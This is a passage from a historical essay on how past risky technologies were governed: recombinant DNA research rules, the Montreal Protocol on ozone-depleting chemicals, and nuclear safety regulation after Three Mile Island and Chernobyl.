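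Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them quickly and scientists would accept them more readily. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate the research it paid for. Friends of the Earth sued because NIH had not completed an environmental impact statement before allowing the research. NIH finished the statement in October 1977, sixteen months after issuing the guidelines.

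### Cambridge writes its own law

Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. On the evening NIH released the guidelines, the city council held a public hearing. In MIT's recording of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

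The council also created a review board of residents. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, lists among the board's members a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and unanimously recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Vellucci was unhappy with the recommendation. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that in January he asked for the prohibition to be extended by 90 days and got 30. His amendment for a complete ban failed in February, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance then passed 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977, less than eight months after the first hearing.

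The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) closed the funding gap within the city by applying the NIH guidelines to every experiment, whoever paid for it. It also added requirements:

- Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened host of at least the second biological level.
- Institutions had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers.
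- A city biohazards committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories, and each institution's own committee needed a member from the community.
- Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

The city banned experiments that needed stronger containment than this. If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the change applied in Cambridge only if the city committee approved it.

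Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws, according to Cambridge Day. In 1980 the Cambridge council recalled the review board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city then adopted stricter rules for companies than for universities. The biotechnology company Biogen still opened a laboratory there in 1983, and 130 companies now hold permits. City officials say the clear rules attracted companies. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway, but the rules evidently did not keep them away.

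### The failure in Congress and the British alternative

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories and researchers, and one approach would have stopped all the research until the government had assessed the risks. Four committees held long hearings in 1977. The main Senate bill, S. 1217, cleared its committee that July, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, cleared two committees in the spring of 1978. Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber.

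The National Library of Medicine attributes the failure to divisions within Congress. Some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others wanted to leave the matter to local governments. A major dispute was whether federal law should override stricter local rules. A similar question had blocked the oil-spill bill for years. After its experience in Cambridge, Harvard lobbied for federal control. Fredrickson's staff had drafted the first and mildest bill, largely to override local regulation for a limited time, but more ambitious proposals soon displaced it. No accident forced a settlement. By 1978 many scientists thought the existing guidelines were already too strict, which weakened the case for a law.

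Britain gained legal control over genetic engineering in private laboratories without passing a new statute on genetics. A government working party reported on the technique in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. A second committee, under Sir Robert Williams, led to the creation of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which advised on individual experiments and included trade union and public representatives as well as scientists. In 1978 ministers used a 1974 workplace safety law to require laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work. The law covered employers in general, so the requirement applied to companies as well as universities.

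### Loosening the rules

Johnson's briefing lists the main revisions to the American guidelines. Many concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80 per cent of experiments.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for *E. coli* experiments, and a procedure for regular revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, and less reporting to NIH |
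| November 1980 | Lower containment for more types of host |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Guidelines simplified again, but still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The committee that made these later changes no longer consisted only of specialists. In December 1978 the government appointed fourteen new members, including six who were not biologists. Fredrickson had doubts about them at first but later thought that they had eased the political conflict. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the signers of the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. The committee rejected this proposal in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for the version that kept the rules compulsory.

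By then companies wanted to sell engineered products and release some of them outdoors, and rules written for laboratories were poorly suited to controlling this. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among agencies under existing laws. The FDA took drugs and most foods, the Department of Agriculture took crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and certain microbes. The Framework generally treated a product according to its use and risks, whether or not its makers had used gene splicing. Twelve years after the Berg letter, companies had clearer legal duties, but Congress had still not passed a law on genetic engineering. According to Fredrickson, by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the agencies' coordinating committee until the committee was reformed.

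### Did the scientists regulate themselves well?

The simplest defence of the biologists is that the system worked as they had said it would, with strict precautions at first that were relaxed as they learned more. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. A conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous pathogen by accident, and experts who met at Ascot in England the next year were similarly reassuring about work with viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic disease. Fredrickson warns against judging the decisions of 1975 by this later record, since nobody could have known it then.

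NIH, however, relaxed the rules before all the evidence was in. The Berg letter had asked for experiments to measure the hazards. Some tests began in the following years, but NIH published its plan for a full risk-assessment programme only in April 1979, more than three months after it first relaxed the rules. Commercial interest was growing at the same time, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 that inventors could patent engineered organisms. The scientific case for treating K-12 more leniently was good, but researchers' impatience and commercial interest probably influenced the timing.

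Critics argue that the biologists regulated themselves mainly to keep others from doing it. Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation" and discusses biomedical research as an "affected industry", like any other business facing regulation. Some evidence supports the critics. At Asilomar, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg worried aloud that the plasmid panel's proposals might end up "crystallizing into legislation", and twenty years later Berg and Singer credited the scientists' openness with helping them avoid restrictive laws. But the biologists objected to rules they could not easily change or influence, not to every law. Both NIH and Harvard wanted a federal statute that would override the cities.

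The critics have a stronger case when they say that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation, but the organisers never put it up for formal discussion. A French participant later regretted that no ecologists with a global outlook had attended. The final statement covered laboratory accidents in detail. It mentioned large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture as a future problem, and did not discuss weapons or the alteration of human genes.

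Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that self-policing was only a small part of how the United States came to govern genetic engineering, citing the months of public debate in Cambridge and other cities. But Cambridge's residents ended up close to the NIH position, which suggests that the scientists' laboratory rules were reasonable. Their agreement doesn't resolve the complaint about the agenda, because the city also asked mainly whether the laboratories were safe.

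In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, because it thought the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. The Soviet Union was secretly violating the convention at the time.

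## Chemicals that destroy ozone, 1974 to 1996

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned about them in 1974. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use, and in 1992 they agreed to end it in richer countries by 1996. The protocol included a procedure for tightening its limits, which governments used twice within five years, whereas arms treaties of the same era proved hard to strengthen once they were in force.

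### The 1974 prediction

Researchers at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. They were cheap, non-toxic and very stable, which made them useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam insulation, and for cleaning metal parts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

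Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, and that if emissions continued at the same rate, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. The gases also take years to reach the stratosphere, so if governments waited to stop emissions until they could measure the damage, ozone loss would keep growing for a while afterward.

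### The aerosol ban and the idle years

DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

Consumers and other companies acted before federal regulators did. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned them in sprays the same month. In September 1976, the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to delay regulation. The FDA and EPA proposed a phase-out a month later anyway.

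Under the final rules, issued in March 1978, companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and stop shipping the cans between states on 15 April 1979 (EPA, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products*, 1978). Some medical and industrial sprays were exempt. Emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, so EPA (1993) gave the ban too much credit when it said the ban had cut aerosol use by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption.

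CFCs were easy to replace in sprays, because manufacturers could switch to other gases or a hand pump. In 1980 EPA proposed to regulate the remaining uses and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped to organise producers and users into a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but the proposal had little support anyway. The public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans, and the new Reagan administration did not want more regulation. The National Academy, which had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, also lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent in reports of 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

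Most European governments had rejected an aerosol ban, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market by acting alone. In 1983, world output of the two main CFCs was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak but about 7 per cent higher than the year before.

### The Vienna Convention and the ozone hole

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had run treaty talks since 1982. Its head, Mostafa Tolba, opened the final conference in Vienna on 18 March 1985. In *Facing a Distant Threat* (Tolba, 1985), he told delegates that ozone depletion "is not yet upon us" and praised them for acting early. He rejected the argument that companies could keep producing CFCs because nobody had yet recorded a significant loss of ozone.

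The Vienna Convention, adopted four days later, committed its members to research, to sharing information, and to controlling activities that proved harmful, but it set no limit on CFCs. A separate protocol on CFCs was unfinished. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) contains a resolution directing UNEP to continue work on the protocol and hold another conference, "if possible in 1987". Japan objected that even the decision to continue should wait for the next scientific review.

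Tolba was wrong about the depletion. Since the late 1970s, British scientists at Halley Research Station in Antarctica had been measuring less ozone each spring, and by 1984 the layer was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. They published the finding in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. Atmospheric models had suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) proposed as a possible explanation that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. Other scientists argued for natural causes.

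### From Vienna to Montreal

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the forecasts. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and the company expected growth to continue indefinitely. Steed and McFarland found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tested. They recommended capping production at existing levels, and senior managers agreed.

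In September 1986, DuPont announced that it now supported a protocol to limit worldwide CFC emissions, although it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if customers or regulators provided the incentive. After this concession, opponents of regulation could no longer argue that the world had no alternative to CFCs.

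Governments were still far apart when they met in Geneva that December. According to a report in the *International Herald Tribune*, filed with Tolba's speech, the United States wanted an early freeze followed by a cut of about 95 per cent. The European Community, which had previously wanted to let production grow by 30 per cent, offered to freeze two of the five main CFCs. Nine months later, on 16 September 1987, about two dozen countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

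### A treaty designed to tighten

The original text, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), capped each country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, at 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993, and at 50 per cent from mid-1998. Production had similar limits, with small allowances. The treaty also froze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels from 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by its power to destroy ozone, so a country could cut whichever of the five CFCs was easiest to replace.

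The last cut in the limits, from 80 to 50 per cent, would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. They could then adjust the cuts for any gas already on the list. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could decide. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notice, without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical required the slower process of amending the treaty.

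Other clauses discouraged countries from staying out. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the listed gases from non-members, and bans on products containing them were to follow. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it met the same limits as members.

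Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that amount. The treaty promised them technology and help with financing but created no fund.

The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries or blocs, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain, West Germany and the European Community did so on 16 December, and the treaty took effect on schedule.

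The negotiators signed the agreement without proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Almost immediately afterwards, a research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's reactions. This finding strongly implicated chlorine. In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel confirmed the link and reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere.

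The governments acted before they had proof, but the Protocol fell slightly short of safety-first governance. It restricted a short list of gases, and companies could sell any other chemical without first showing that it was harmless to ozone. Members later had to add more substances, including some of the replacements for the original gases.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company called for a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that DuPont's analysis now showed the Montreal limits would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century. Three senators had also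 recently reminded the company of its old promise to stop production, though DuPont denied that their letter had affected its decision.

Members used the treaty's review process to adopt much stricter limits. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) gives the later dates in this table.

| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
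| Vienna, March 1985 | None |
| Montreal, September 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998–99 |
| London, June 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Phase-out by 1 January 1996 |

At the London meeting, the main obstacle was money. Industrial countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem. But their own use was growing quickly, and the treaty would fail if they stayed out. The richer countries agreed to set up a multilateral fund to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. They also promised easier access to new technology but rejected compulsory licensing, a decision that protected DuPont and the other companies developing substitutes.

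Before Copenhagen, President George H. W. Bush had announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995. DuPont had encouraged EPA to speed up the timetable. By April 1993 the Protocol had 107 members.

Countries signed the treaty 28 months after the ozone hole was reported, but almost eleven years after the first warning. Richer countries took another eight years to reach the phase-out date. The treaty has lasted. It relies on statistics that members report themselves and has no inspectors, but scientists can detect illegal emissions in the air. *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* describes a 2019 study in *Nature* that traced a rise in CFC-11 to two Chinese provinces.

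### What made the difference

Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole a political trigger, "even if it was not a scientific one". A hole was far easier to picture than a gradual decline, and it alarmed scientists because they had not predicted it. The Vienna conference had asked for a protocol by 1987 before the discovery was published, so the hole did not set the timetable. It more likely affected how deep a cut governments would accept. It may have influenced DuPont less directly. In its statement of September 1986, the company did not mention the hole and based its case for limits on the renewed growth in production and on the greenhouse effect.

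Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the industry, and DuPont had identified several workable substitutes by 1980. Both conditions helped, but they already existed when EPA's 1980 proposal failed. The substitutes were not for sale because they cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal, but a treaty could create a market for them.

DuPont had commercial reasons to want that market. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Most users could absorb the increase, since CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont has always given a different explanation. It told Congress in 2007 that it had acted voluntarily in 1988 because of the scientific consensus. The scientific report explains why Heckert's position changed within three weeks,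 but not why the company was ready to change. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, trace that readiness to the commercial decisions of 1986.

Smith (1998) writes that DuPont lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one. DuPont can only have lobbied for the stronger one after March 1988. Until then it wanted growth to stop but saw no scientific need for an immediate reduction, and it accepted the 50 per cent cut partly to avoid harsher rules at home.

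American pressure had much of its effect through that fear of domestic rules. EPA officials were saying in 1986 that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont and the Alliance concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. After losing sales to European rivals over aerosols, they preferred a treaty that would bind everyone. The US government, which demanded a 95 per cent cut, and DuPont, which wanted equal treatment, therefore pushed Europe in the same direction.

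DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed CFC sales in 1989 and limited some of the substitutes in 1990. Electronics companies had bought DuPont's most profitable CFC to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards.

### Why greenhouse gases were different

Many people expected the Montreal Protocol to be a model for a climate treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted this in 1997 because the costs would fall on different groups. Phasing out CFCs offered the main producers a more profitable product and spread the cost thinly among users. Cutting greenhouse gases would impose concentrated costs on particular industries, while everyone would share the benefits. Smith compares the oil companies of the 1990s to DuPont, which led the opposition to further controls until 1986.

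CFCs were also a much smaller business than fossil fuels. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the world market for CFCs at $2.7 billion a year. Carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, which nearly every industry depended on, and no oil company could expect to replace its main product with a more expensive one within five years. Scheduled reviews and binding adjustments help governments tighten a limit they have already accepted, but they give an industry with no profitable alternative little reason to accept a first limit.

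The Protocol did come to cover one group of greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that DuPont and its competitors developed to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they trap heat strongly. Members later added them to the treaty, as the list of controls in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows. The Protocol could control HFCs in much the same way as CFCs because they had similar uses and came from the same industry.

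## Nuclear power after three accidents, 1979 to 2023

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a slow hazard that chemists had predicted, whereas the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 were sudden. Each accident wrecked at least one reactor and frightened people far from the plant, but the responses had little in common. American power companies set up their own inspectorate after Three Mile Island, and governments signed two short treaties after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, Germany gave up nuclear power and Japan replaced its regulator.

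### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began overseeing American reactors in January 1975. Congress created it by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, whose critics objected that one agency was both promoting nuclear power and policing it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the accident at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 a pressure relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the plant's second reactor. The control panel did not show this clearly, and the operators, not realising that the reactor was losing coolant, cut the flow from the emergency cooling system to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days.

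The failure had precedents. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, recounts a similar chain of events in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. That year the engineer Carlyle Michelson also drafted an analysis showing how a water gauge could mislead operators about the coolant in the core. Babcock and Wilcox, which made the reactor, and the NRC both received drafts but did not pursue the analysis. Neither gave other plant owners an effective warning about Davis-Besse. These early signs of the fault came about two years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

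Operators were also poorly prepared. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a reactor operator needed only a high-school education and two years' experience in power plants, one of them at a nuclear plant. The pass mark in the licensing exam was 70 per cent. Training covered daily routines and minor faults, and gave operators little help with unforeseen emergencies.

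### The Kemeny report and the licensing pause

President Jimmy Carter announced an independent commission on 5 April, eight days after the accident. He chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead it, and gave the commission six months from its first meeting to report. The Kemeny Commission delivered its report on 30 October. It found that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. It blamed a "mindset" in which everyone worried about machinery and neglected the people running it. It also concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

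The commission made 44 recommendations. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority. On 7 December Carter accepted most of the recommendations but declined to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly because key members of Congress did not support the idea. He also said he would appoint a new NRC chairman from outside the agency.

By then the NRC had stopped issuing licences while it worked out what to change, a moratorium that led to new rules. Oil prices were rising, and Carter urged it to finish within six months because the country did not "have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power". According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC began allowing new plants to load fuel and run low-power tests again in February 1980. In August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident, and over the next nine years it licensed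 more than 40 other reactors.

The NRC made some changes quickly. It installed direct telephone lines from every plant to its headquarters and created an office to study reports of faults across the industry. It stationed at least two inspectors at each site and tightened the training and licensing of operators. Inspectors found 148 violations, but the law capped the fines on the plant's owner at $155,000.

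Emergency planning caused more trouble. In August 1980 the NRC ruled that it would license no new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. Planners had to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. The NRC could not compel state or local governments to take part, and the Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let the agency write plans for those that refused. Officials could therefore obstruct a plant by declining to cooperate, as state and county officials did at Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island that never entered commercial service.

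The NRC gathered its reforms into an action plan, but in March 1980 the commissioners still disagreed about what to include and when each item should take effect. Industry leaders complained that one draft would require 13,000 person-years of work. The new rules raised costs. By early 1985 power companies had cancelled 28 plants, though Walker also lists weak demand for electricity, high interest rates, overruns and bad construction among the causes. No company had ordered a new reactor since 1978, the year before the accident.

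### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The chief executives of the nuclear power companies formed a joint committee within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. They had realised that a serious accident at one plant could ruin every company, including those with good safety records. The sociologist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament, and in it he calls the system they built "communitarian regulation". Its centre is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980, nine months after the accident, with a budget of $11 million from the companies. The companies wanted safer plants, but Walker shows that they also wanted to keep the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) out of their management. Some writers now propose INPO as a model for AI companies.

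INPO's leaders explained their plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on 11 March 1980. The commission's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), records William Lee, INPO's chairman and the president of Duke Power, admitting that the industry had equated safety with regulatory compliance and had learned that this was wrong. INPO's president, Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. He brought to INPO the navy's long practice of sending inspection teams to its reactors.

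Wilkinson planned to send a team of about six people to each plant for one or two weeks. They would examine its management, maintenance, training, radiation controls and emergency preparations, and watch the staff at work. Some inspectors would be on loan from other power companies for a year or two, so that they could take good ideas back to their employers. The teams would judge each plant against "benchmarks of excellence", based on the best practice anywhere in the industry, whereas the NRC enforced minimum standards. The benchmarks would rise as the best plants improved.

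INPO also addressed the failure to learn from Davis-Besse. Plants already had to report unusual events to the NRC. INPO and a sister organisation for technical research, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, would both read every report, and neither could dismiss one without the other's agreement. If a report contained a lesson for other plants, each company would have to say what it had done in response, and INPO's inspectors would then check that it had done so.

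INPO came to inspect every plant for two weeks once every two years, according to Fertel (2009), *Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Afterwards it briefed the company's leaders, including the chief executive, on the plant's weaknesses and overall standing. Once a year all the chief executives met in private to discuss good and poor performance. Marvin Fertel ran the industry's lobbying organisation and predictably praised the system, but his description of the procedure is useful. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who stood to lose from his mistakes, which one scholar, quoted by Walker, called "management by embarrassment".

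In 1985 INPO made training a separate programme by founding the National Academy for Nuclear Training. A board of academics and executives decided whether to accredit each plant's courses. The whole industry had shared four control-room simulators before the accident, but by 2009 every plant had its own.

Insurance gave INPO some financial leverage, though less than its founders first intended. In 1980 the companies were setting up an insurer to cover the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. It would charge a premium of about $1.7 million per reactor per year and, starting six months after an accident, pay $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. Lee expected INPO eventually to certify which companies were eligible. But lawyers saw an antitrust risk in making INPO membership a condition of coverage from the start, and the insurer had not decided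 how it would use INPO's findings. By 2009 INPO was passing its assessments to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which used them as one source for rating each company. Lee had argued in 1980 that the formal link hardly mattered, because a bad assessment would also make it harder for a company to raise money.

The NRC's commissioners welcomed INPO with some caution. Peter Bradford warned that industries regulating themselves sometimes end up "protecting the lowest common denominator". Lee hoped the NRC would one day rely on INPO's standards as it relied on engineers' codes for pressure equipment. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, replied that his staff had to do their own job unless the law changed or the commission formally found that another system met its requirements. INPO therefore inspected plants alongside a public regulator that could close them.

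### What happened to safety

American plants became more reliable. Walker reports that reactors produced power 50 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and 70 per cent a decade later. Automatic shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the mid-1980s. Fertel, quoting the NRC, reported that unplanned shutdowns had fallen nearly tenfold over two decades and that workers' exposure was about one-sixth of its 1985 level. By 2008 the average plant was running more than 90 per cent of the time.

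It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC was imposing new rules in the same years, and companies had a strong commercial reason to keep expensive plants running. Every nuclear power company joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Rees bases his favourable account on more than a hundred interviews, which can show how managers responded to INPO's pressure but cannot separate INPO's effect on accident rates from the NRC's.

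### Peach Bottom and the limits of secrecy

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of INPO's methods because its owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted them. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board, marked private and confidential. Austin sent the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf (Austin 1988), and the NRC's copy bears a stamp from a later freedom-of-information request. The letter discusses ratings that INPO normally shared only with the companies.

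In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and put the plant in category 5, the lowest. Pate wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately in April 1986. Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by an advocacy group, quotes Pate telling him that staff performance would not improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change. In late 1986 the plant's rating improved to category 4.

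In June 1986 the NRC sent the company a report criticising its poor management and defensive attitude, and that November the NRC's chairman also met the chief executive in private. On 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warning, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down following reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

The company's own interviews later turned up worse stories. One witness described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and paper-ball fights. The company at first refused to show INPO the interviews, but gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. Its managers also kept blaming bad operators at a single plant, while INPO blamed head office. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing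 he had heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

INPO then bypassed the managers and appealed to the board, and its pressure helped remove the chief executive and other senior officials. The plant stayed closed for two years. INPO had identified the trouble early and correctly traced it to senior management, but its pressure succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant. Before then, its private warnings had changed little, and the public, the company's investors and people living nearby did not know that the plant had the worst possible rating.

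The usual argument for secrecy is that workers and managers speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. INPO's founders had not originally planned to keep inspection results secret. In 1980 Wilkinson told the NRC that he expected the results to be made public. Lee then explained that each company would decide whether to publish its own, and said that every company he had asked intended to. Keeping ratings private may well have made inspections more candid, but at Peach Bottom it also protected a chief executive who did not want to act.

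Other critics worried that the NRC was relying too heavily on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had given in to pressure and "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC had not abandoned its powers, since it closed Peach Bottom that same year, but the complaint shows that at least one NRC official thought self-regulation was replacing the public rules it was supposed to supplement.

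### Chernobyl and the treaties of 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test with safety systems switched off when they lost control of the fourth reactor. It exploded, and it had no containment building to hold back the radioactive material. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

Governments responded first to that silence. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, they adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and threaten their safety. It took effect on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The other sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident,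 but lets each government decide whether it can provide any. It took effect in February 1987.

Negotiators could work this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The duties were also light, since a government had to do nothing until an accident happened, and every country stood to gain from its neighbours' early warnings. Neither convention required anyone to build or run a reactor more safely.

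Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member must license its plants, review the safety of existing ones and give its regulator adequate powers. It must also effectively separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy. If a member cannot bring an unsafe plant up to standard, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, though it may take its energy needs into account.

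Enforcement of the Convention on Nuclear Safety works somewhat like INPO's annual meeting. Members write reports on their own plants, and other members question them at review meetings. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and it sets general principles instead of detailed technical limits. Governments regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility and did not want a treaty to determine which plants they had to close. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have strengthened the duty to prevent and limit large radioactive releases. Members could not agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a declaration that is not legally binding.

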